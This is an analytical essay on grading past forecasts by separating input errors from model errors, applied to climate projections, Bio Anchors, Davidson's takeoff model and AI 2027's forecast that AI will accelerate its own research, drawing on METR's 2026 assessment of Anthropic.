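A pace multiplier can show that events are running late, but not why. The writer may have misunderstood how AI progress works, or understood it well but guessed wrong about an input, such as the growth in computing power. If a scenario comes with a working model, a grader can often find out which by rerunning the model with the inputs that actually occurred.

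### The procedure

The grader starts with the model exactly as its writer published it, replaces each assumed input with the observed one, and changes nothing else. The total error then splits into two parts:

published − actual = (published − re-run) + (re-run − actual)

The first bracket is the error from the inputs, and the second is the error from the model plus any measurement error. In this invented example, three models forecast the length of coding task that AI would complete by the end of 2026. The true figure is 20 hours.

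| Model | Published | Re-run | Error from inputs | Error from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 22 | 18 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 38 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 35 | −15 | 15 |

A and B missed by the same amount, but better inputs would fix only A's forecast, because B's model is wrong. C's forecast was exactly right because its writer underestimated the inputs and its model overestimated their effect. These errors cancelled out, so correcting only the inputs would make the forecast worse.

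The procedure works only if the model stays fixed. When Nebel and colleagues refitted World3, they changed its parameters to bring its output closer to the data, so the remaining error is weak evidence of how accurate the original version was.

### Seventeen climate projections

Climate scientists claim to understand how the planet responds to greenhouse gases, but they can't be expected to predict future emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and politics. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore judged old projections both with and without an allowance for wrong inputs.

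They found 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993 that gave both a future temperature path and the greenhouse gas levels used to produce it. These contained 14 projections, and the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) added three more. The team compared each projection with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They left the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main analysis because ten years of data was too little.

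They did not run the old models again. They used a shortcut that needs only published figures, and compared how much warming each model produced per unit of *forcing*. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other causes, in watts per square metre. The formula is:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in forcing from human causes. The team estimated their ratio from the slope of a line fitted to the data. Multiplying this ratio by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives the short-run warming from such a doubling. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.8 units of forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C from 1.2 units. The projection was 50% too warm, but the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases, so the whole error came from the forcing.

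Hausfather and colleagues counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed on temperature, and 14 passed on implied response. Together, the two tests sort the projections into four groups, much like the four outcomes for a scenario's mechanism and schedule.

| | Response consistent | Response inconsistent |
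|---|---|---|
| **Temperature consistent** | 9 | 1 |
| **Temperature inconsistent** | 5 | 2 |

The five projections in the lower left had the wrong temperatures but an acceptable response. A grader who looked only at the temperatures would have rejected them all.

The rise from ten to 14 may overstate the improvement. The team also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a forecast of no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests. Past forcing is uncertain, which in most cases widens the intervals for the response and makes them more likely to include zero. Some projections probably passed the second test partly because it was less strict.

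### Hansen's 1988 projection

The best-known projection in the study came from James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA, and it featured in testimony to Congress in 1988. They ran one model with three paths for future emissions. Scenario A was deliberately high, B was "perhaps the most plausible", and C assumed drastic cuts.

| Scenario | Growth in forcing | Skill on temperature | Skill on response |
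|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster than observed | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% faster than observed | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly none after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Critics have attacked Scenario B for overestimating the warming by about 54%. But its forcing also grew 27% too fast, mostly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of gases that includes refrigerants, than there turned out to be. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model would have been about 21% too warm with the right forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21).

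Part of the remaining 21% comes from comparing different kinds of temperature. The model figures use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans. According to Hausfather and colleagues, model trends are about 7% lower when calculated from the same mix of air and water temperatures, which would reduce the excess to about 13%. Even without this correction, the published comparison finds B's response consistent with observations.

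Scenario C shows how the shortcut can fail. It had the best temperature score of the three, although it assumed emission cuts that never happened, and the worst response score. All three runs used the same model physics. In C, the forcing levelled off after 2000, but the temperature could keep rising because oceans warm slowly. Dividing that continued warming by almost no new forcing makes the response look too strong. The ratio works only if the inputs change steadily and at roughly the observed rate. Rerunning Hansen's model with observed forcing would avoid this problem.

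### Errors that cancel

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was the only one in the upper right of the table, where the temperature was right but the response was wrong. Its temperature score of 0.91 was the second highest, and its response score was only 0.41.

Mitchell's projection shared two errors with several others from the 1970s. The models left out the delay in warming while the oceans absorb heat, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. Because the two errors roughly cancelled, adding methane in 1975 without also adding the ocean delay would have made the physics more complete but the forecast worse.

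World3 had the same problem with population. Its birth and death rates were both too high, but together they produced the correct total. Wallace Broecker, who made one of the projections from the 1970s, later wrote a paper called *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*. When the Hausfather study came out, the climate science blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". That conclusion is fair, and the "mostly" is needed, because nine projections passed both tests and only one passed on temperature alone.

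### Bio Anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

Forecasters have long used the growth of computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, based on an estimate of the brain's operations per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

The most influential version is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, which she wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train an AGI, and then how soon anyone could afford that many.

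Her first estimate was a weighted average of several biological comparisons, the "anchors". One was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^45 FLOP. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan. For the second estimate, she projected spending on computation, its price, and algorithmic progress, which lets developers train an equally good AI with less computation. Together these give the growth of *effective compute*, which is the physical amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

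Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published an extended model in 2023 that included the feedback loop from automating research on both chips and algorithms. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. AI far better than humans would follow within another year. Including the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI about ten years earlier, to 2043.

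### How wrong the inputs were

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using measurements from the research group Epoch AI. Alexander discussed it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) and applied most of its criticisms to Cotra's report too. His figures are yearly multiples, so 3 means tripling every year.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Observed |
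|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8 (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The forecasts of spending and price were close, which is impressive for work done before the AI boom. Cotra and Davidson didn't account for longer training runs, which also raised the growth of physical compute, but most of the error came from the forecasts of algorithmic progress.

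A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. If effective compute grows g times a year, the time to cover that distance is:

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

At 3.6 times a year, this takes about 22 years from 2020, which puts AGI in 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes about 12, which puts AGI in 2032. Correcting only algorithmic progress gives 13 years, so that input accounts for nearly all of the difference. The calculation is illustrative, because it assumes a single threshold and growth that never slows. These simplifications matter, since at Cotra's rate the calculation gives a date about a decade earlier than the median in her report.

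The growth rates are also less certain than they look. Crox estimates that effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model and about 12 times a year in reality. The same total growth would take 30 years at the first rate and 11 at the second. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error in growth, measured on a log scale, using Alexander's numbers, but only about half using Crox's, with physical compute accounting for the rest. Nobody can measure algorithmic progress as directly as climate scientists measure carbon dioxide in the air. Epoch AI had to infer it from a limited number of models and could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data.

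### How the estimate of algorithmic progress went wrong

Cotra relied mainly on one 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation later systems needed to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on such a narrow and popular test would overstate progress towards AGI, so she assumed a slower rate.

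Halving every 16 months means about a 1.7-fold improvement each year. On a log scale, her reduction of that rate to 1.3 therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the study accounts for the rest. Astral Codex Ten attributes the study's slow rate to its choice of task, matching AlexNet, which had become easy. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

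Cotra had warned readers that of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". She also let them change the inputs. Even so, her model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as most forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that this was overconfident, because the model used single numbers for important inputs that should have been probability distributions. Giving a range for each input would also help a grader judge how wrong the forecaster was. An observed value of 3 is far outside a range of 1.2 to 1.5 but within a range of 1.2 to 4.

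### Where the 2030 date comes from

Alexander writes that Davidson's model, recalculated with Epoch AI's numbers, gives AGI in 2030. Crox, who did the recalculation, did more than re-run the model with observed inputs. He changed its growth rates and also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation of the economy from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
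|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is roughly the average of three scenarios that Crox worked out separately in spreadsheets. Full automation happens in 2026 in the first scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the second, and in 2035 in the third. There is almost no time left for the first to come true.

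The second row, which moves the date forward by about five years, is the closest to a pure re-run. The other change is a refit, because Crox chose the new requirement to match what he thought AI could already do. He estimated that the systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then worked upwards from that estimate using Davidson's model, in which going from 1% to 100% takes about a millionfold increase.

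The same comparison shows an error in the original model that correcting the growth rates can't fix. If full automation needs 10^36 FLOP, automating 1% of tasks needs about 10^30, a thousand times more than those systems had. Crox estimated that they could already do between 1% and 10% of tasks, though he admitted that there was little data to support this. If his estimate is roughly right, Davidson's inputs and his threshold were both wrong.

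The two corrections also overlap. Correcting growth first saves about five years, but correcting it after the requirement saves only about three. The lower requirement saves eight years by itself and six once growth is faster, because reducing the gap saves less time when AI is crossing it quickly. Growth therefore accounts for three to five of the eleven years, depending on the order. A grader should report both figures, because reporting only one would let them choose the order that puts more blame on the part they like least.

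### The missing outcome

Hausfather's team compared projections with observed temperatures. AGI has not arrived, so nobody knows how large the error in Bio Anchors or Davidson's model is. Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra's date to be about twenty years too late by comparing it with what forecasters believe in 2026. Many of those forecasters rely on the same trends in computing power and algorithms that went into the corrected model, so their forecasts were likely to agree somewhat with the model's even if both are wrong.

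Arrival in 2030 would not confirm the threshold either. Ten years of growth at 10.7 times a year adds up to 10.3 orders of magnitude, while growth at 3.6 times a year adds up to 5.6. A forecaster who assumed a low threshold and slow growth could therefore have given the same date as one who assumed a high threshold and fast growth. To tell them apart, a grader would have to record how much effective compute the first AGI took to train and compare that with each forecaster's threshold.

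Cotra's threshold may also contain errors that cancel. Alexander thinks some of her anchors now look wrong, because AI that can handle only tasks lasting seconds is clearly not AGI, and AGI probably won't need to plan for years. But the anchors that are too low offset those that are too high. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changes the result. He can't tell whether the method worked or Cotra was lucky.

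A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, raised a more serious problem, which Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient a machine would be than a brain. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

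That might be tolerable if algorithmic progress is slow. Twenty years of progress reduces the computation required by a factor of about 190 at 1.3 times a year, but by about 3.5 billion at 3 times a year. Correcting the input therefore makes the threshold harder to trust, because which year's algorithms it assumes now matters far more.

### Inputs that are part of the mechanism

Cotra assumed a rate of algorithmic progress as an input to Bio Anchors. Davidson's model instead calculates that progress from the growth in researchers and computing power devoted to improving algorithms. In the model, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

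Crox kept the figure of 1.25, which he thought Epoch AI's research supported, but raised the growth of research effort to 2.4 times a year because that gives the observed rate of progress (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He worked backwards to this input from the result, so it wasn't observed either.

Another grader could have kept the original growth in effort, about 18% a year, and made the returns more than five times as high, which would also give algorithmic progress of 3 times a year. Both versions would fit the past equally well, so the rate of algorithmic progress alone can't show which is right. But higher returns would make the feedback loop much more explosive once AI starts doing the research. A grader could choose between the two versions using data on how many researchers companies employ and how much computing power they use for experiments.

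Wrong inputs become harder to separate from a wrong model as AI does more of the research. Suppose that humans alone improve algorithms by a factor of 3 each year, and AI then makes this research three times as fast. Each year now brings three years of progress, so the yearly factor becomes 27. A grader who enters 27 into a simple trend model will get an accurate date even though the model has no feedback loop, while entering it into Davidson's model as the human rate will count AI's contribution twice.

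Alexander could reasonably ignore AI's effect on its own development for the years up to 2025, when AI had barely begun to speed it up. Ignoring it is riskier for data from late 2026, when, by METR's estimate, Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. Investment raises a similar problem, because impressive AI attracts money that buys more chips. In Davidson's model, spending jumps once investors recognise what AI can do.

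The remedy is to enter only quantities that the mechanism doesn't produce and let the model calculate the rest. For a model of automated research, a grader could enter the number of human researchers and the supply of chips, then check whether the calculated rate of algorithmic progress matches the observed rate. If AI has affected an input, the grader can use the input's observed values until the effect became large, and the writer's original assumption after that.

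### Scenarios without a model to run

The models published with AI 2027 could be re-run with different inputs, but the scenario itself could not, because it also depends on a theft, a committee vote and other events that the models don't generate.

The climate shortcut can still help, because it needs only a published path for an input and another for the result. Suppose a scenario has effective compute growing 100-fold over two years and the time horizon doubling six times, which is three doublings for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows only 30-fold and the horizon doubles four and a half times, the ratio is still about three. The horizon fell short because compute did, and the writer was right about how the two are related.

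As with Hansen's Scenario C, the ratio is misleading if the result lags behind the input. If a company stops buying chips but spends another year learning to use the ones it has, AI will seem to improve a great deal for very little compute. So the grader should compare periods long enough that the lag matters little.

For events without a curve, such as the theft, the writer has to say in advance how a change in inputs would affect them. AI 2027 could have stated, for example, that if computing power grew half as fast as assumed, the theft would come a year later. Otherwise, the writer can blame the inputs for any missed date, and the grader cannot check that explanation.

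## Testing whether the causal mechanism is right

A model can match the data once a grader has corrected its inputs and still have the wrong causes. To test the causes, a grader has to compare the scenario's mechanism with rival mechanisms. This takes four steps:

1. Write down the rivals in a form that the people who believe in them would accept.
2. Find observations on which the rivals differ, in whatever year those observations come.
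3. Record the probability that each rival gives to each possible result, before anyone knows the result.
4. Compare the probabilities that the rivals gave to what actually happened.

The people who graded World3 got stuck at the second step because the runs they most wanted to tell apart had nearly the same early curves.

### Three accounts of AI progress

AI 2027's mechanism is the software feedback loop, in which progress accelerates even if the stock of chips stays the same. One alternative mechanism is compute growth, in which AI improves steadily because companies buy more computing power, while AI's help with research adds little.

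Another rival is slow diffusion through the economy, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to make factories more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI's effects to arrive as fast as organisations change, however good the models become.

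| | Software loop | Compute growth | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Research labour speeds up, then algorithms improve faster, then models do | Chips and data centres come first, then better models | Models improve first, products follow, and changes in how people work come last |
| Lags | Each round of improvement is shorter than the last | Roughly constant, because data centres and training runs take time | Years or decades from a capability to its economic effect |
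| Link that has to hold | Progress speeds up without extra computing power | A company that stops adding computing power slows down, even with excellent AI tools | A better model changes little until organisations reorganise around it |
| Most awkward result | AI does far more of the research and progress doesn't speed up | Progress doubles while computing power stays on trend | Hospitals or courts hand over most of their work within a year or two |

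None of these entries contains a date, so a grader can check them even if everything happens five years late.

Slow diffusion can be true at the same time as the other two because it mostly concerns the world outside AI companies. Research at one company could double in speed while hospitals carry on as before, which would fit both the loop and Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Slow diffusion conflicts with the loop only in a stronger form, in which experiments, data collection and real-world testing also hold back AI companies.

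### Turning a result into odds

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that one mechanism gave to a result, divided by the probability that its rival gave. It says how far the result should move someone's odds between the two:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

One possible result is that, in the year after AI starts to write most of a company's code, the company's models improve at least 1.5 times as fast as before, while the computing power used for training stays on its old trend. The probabilities in the table are invented.

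| | Belief before | Probability of the result | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software loop | 30% | 60% | 67% | 16% |
| Compute growth | 40% | 15% | 22% | 47% |
| Slow diffusion | 30% | 10% | 11% | 37% |

Each value in the fourth column is the product of the second and third columns (0.18, 0.06 and 0.03) divided by the sum of those products, 0.27. The likelihood ratio of the loop to compute growth is 4, so the odds of the loop relative to compute growth rise from 3:4 to 3:1.

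A continued rise in benchmark scores is weaker evidence. If its chance was 95% under both the loop and compute growth, and 90% under slow diffusion, belief in the loop stays at about 30%. A scenario writer could collect dozens of such successes without learning whether the loop or compute growth is the right mechanism.

Results also have to be independent evidence before a grader multiplies their likelihood ratios. If one strong model sets records on five coding tests, the grader should count those records as roughly one piece of evidence.

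### What the productivity trials measured

The loop starts with AI that speeds up programming. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomized trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

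This was evidence against the view that AI was already speeding up research, but it hardly distinguishes the three mechanisms. AI 2027 also describes the agents of mid-2025 as clumsy, and the loop starts with later systems. Even if a slowdown was only half as likely under the loop as under the other two mechanisms, the probability assigned to the loop would fall from 30% to about 18%.

The trial's more lasting result is that the developers overestimated their speed by about half in their self-reports. They thought tasks took 20% less time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they worked only 0.84 times as fast.

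METR ran a follow-up later in 2025 and found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which the AI Futures Project thinks are too low. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks where it would have helped them most. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR considered the new study too confounded to measure the speed-up cleanly, although the participants' behaviour suggested that AI was helping more than it had a year earlier. That inference is plausible, but the developers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

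Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone must make a researcher more than twice as productive overall. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption about the value of a line is the weak point, because AI makes code so easy to write that people have less reason to keep it short.

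### METR's report on Anthropic

Several steps separate a programmer's speed from the speed of AI progress, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

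The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The analysis compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
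| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The team was also not unanimous. All of this concerns well-specified tasks, so the pace on messier work could differ.

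A test of the mechanism needs to establish the cause of the acceleration as well as its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about this share, and that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

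Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A grader should therefore treat the figure as the judgment of well-informed people and ask how often such people would say 80% if the truth were 40%. The people who made this guess call it substantially uncertain, so the grader can't assume that such an error would almost never happen.

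### How much faster the researchers would have to be

One way to check the claim is to work out what else would have to be true if it were correct. Cotra (2026) does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by calculating how much more research labour Anthropic would need if AI had doubled the company's overall progress. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the report.

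Because training compute also drives overall progress, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double it on their own. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to:

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. Cotra then raised her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

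In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra thought this matched her estimate surprisingly well. If the staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, the real figure would be about eight, which is still in her range, but nobody knows whether the bias is the same. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The Slack polls, in which staff voted by emoji, are unlikely to be better evidence.

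### Other causes of the same acceleration

METR ruled out training compute, but companies also use a great deal of computing power to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to:

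labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If computing power for research stays on trend, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power also doubles, twice the labour is enough, and labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration on a log scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Whether this counts against the loop depends on how the loop is defined. If better AI made it worth buying chips for experiments, AI did cause the acceleration, partly by increasing the company's spending. But the speed of such a loop is limited by how fast companies can obtain chips. In AI 2027's takeoff model, by contrast, progress explodes with no growth in training compute.

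The acceleration might also have been a single jump. On METR's chart, the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the acceleration. A 29-point rise in one year could come from a doubled rate of progress, or from an unchanged rate plus a single jump of 14 points from an unusually large model. Both explanations give the same score today, but over the next year the index should rise another 29 points if the rate doubled and only 15 if there was a single jump.

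A jump alone already looks unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models METR included are not. A jump combined with faster progress is harder to exclude. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted quite well. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also make the later increase look larger. That is one possible reason the figure for all developers is only 1.4.

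The order of events is another test, because a cause has to come before its effect. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst objects that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI was any help to researchers. He suspects companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which would make the acceleration temporary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

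The objection holds for the acceleration of 2024, which can't have come from the loop. It's weaker against METR's result, because METR's earlier period starts in March 2024 and so already includes most of that faster progress. A second acceleration on top of the first still needs explaining. But the first one shows that AI progress can nearly double in speed for ordinary reasons, and any estimate of how likely METR's result was without a loop should account for that.

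### Under 4%

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the AI Futures Project's model, which predicts how AI would accelerate its own development. In the model's three stages, AI automates coding, then research taste, and then keeps improving itself until it reaches superintelligence. At each moment, coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments an AI company runs, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. The results improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute and makes the AI better at coding and research.

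This model's dates for full automation of coding were later than its predecessor's, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. One author told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager to get real-world data on these early speed-ups to compare with the model.

He got the data ten months later, and they went against the revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (If progress is at 1.9 times the historical rate, the excess is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.) In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Others had also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

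A probability of 4% doesn't refute a mechanism, because the result may have been even less likely under a rival. If AI hardly helped with research, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI would have been close to zero. But that wording biases the test towards the loop, because the 1.7 already includes METR's judgment that AI was the main cause. Both sides would accept that the index rose 1.9 times as fast, and fast growth in R&D compute might also have given that result a probability of a few per cent.

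Lifland and colleagues estimate that the 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is five months ahead of AI 2027. The size of the lead depends on how overall progress is converted into algorithmic progress, the measure AI 2027 uses. If algorithms account for half of progress, as the scenario assumes, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means that they improve 2.4 times as fast as with humans alone (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4). AI 2027 has a threefold speed-up in January 2027, so on this rough conversion the world is at most about two months ahead. On either estimate, the speed-up from AI is no longer behind the scenario, although it had the lowest pace multiplier of all in the February grading.

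### Filtering the model's runs

Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast by filtering the model's runs, without changing the model itself. Each run uses parameter values drawn at random from the ranges the team considers plausible. They discarded the runs that didn't reach a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at when the superhuman AI researcher arrived in the rest. If they had started with 10,000 of Kokotajlo's runs, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7 or more.

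They compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered runs, 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

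Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the filtered runs give later dates, because most runs that reached 1.7 had been growing even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies.

All the group's members now think the AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The members also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028.

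Filtering is a sound way to learn about parameters because it applies the rule for updating odds, treating each run as a competing hypothesis. But every run contains the loop, so filtering can't produce evidence for it. The surviving runs would include the loop even if extra R&D compute had caused the whole acceleration. They are also unusual, since each combines extreme values of several parameters. A model that assigned less than 4% probability to what happened may be missing something, and after filtering, its forecasts for 2027 come only from the few runs that happened to fit.

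The authors tried different parameters and changes to the model's structure to find what was missing, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and came to no strong conclusions. The first candidate they list concerns the stage when AI has almost fully automated coding, where the December revision had lowered the speed-up. If that explanation is right, the model could keep its structure and would need a better estimate of how much partial automation helps.

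### A curve that contains its answer

The model published with AI 2027 in April 2025 had drawn a more basic objection. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that its answer came largely from the shape of one curve. The model extrapolates the time horizon. In one version, which had much of the weight, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, all the doublings together take:

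T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. Suppose the goal is a task of 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work. The curve reaches that goal in 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in 41 months from one of 15 seconds. A starting horizon sixty times shorter therefore delays the goal by less than four months, whereas with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months the delay would be about 27 months.

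Titotal also doubted that the past data supported this curve over a plain exponential, and objected to people basing life decisions on the result.

Replying for the authors, Lifland accepted several of the errors titotal had found and changed the model, but defended its faster-than-exponential curve. He argued that an AI that can do any task a human can, of any length, has an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. Doubling the length of a task may also require fewer new skills when the task is already long. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, while going from one minute to two may take new skills.

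These are decent reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but they don't establish when or by how much, and the date depends heavily on both. The authors have since come close to conceding this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists as a huge weakness of the method that people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend and so make vastly different predictions. It also says it's unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. That was one reason the authors added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

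Titotal's test is easy to apply to any model. A grader enters absurd starting data and sees whether the predicted date changes. If it hardly changes, later data that agree with the date provide little evidence about whether the model has the causes right, because those causes had little effect on the date.

### Which links have evidence

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that METR's report moved him strongly towards the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He gives his reasons for each link in the causal chain.

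| Link | Davidson's view after the report |
|---|---|
| Better AI adds research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour speeds up research | Stronger, but a shortage of computing power could still limit it later |
| Faster research produces better AI | A little stronger |

The links also constrain each other. Someone who doubts that AI added much labour still has to explain why progress sped up, and may have to conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought, which would also strengthen the loop. Tadepalli's explanation avoids this conclusion by attributing the extra effort to computing power.

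On the second link, a doubling of speed rules out the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips, provided that R&D compute did stay near its trend. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

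AI 2027 also requires a step from an automated AI researcher to superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report doesn't address this step. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from outside the company. They had no reason to change their minds in November. The AI Futures Model treats the step as another research milestone, so its forecasts for superintelligence shifted with its forecasts for the AI researcher.

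So the report supports the early part of AI 2027's mechanism but leaves the decisive part untested. The strength of that support depends on how fast Anthropic's R&D compute grew, which nobody outside the company knows. Suppose we keep the same starting beliefs as before, and METR's result had a 30% chance under the loop explanation, 8% under slow diffusion and 10% under compute growth. Belief in the loop then rises from 30% to 58%. If R&D compute grew fast enough to raise the chance under compute growth to 20%, belief in the loop rises only to 46%.

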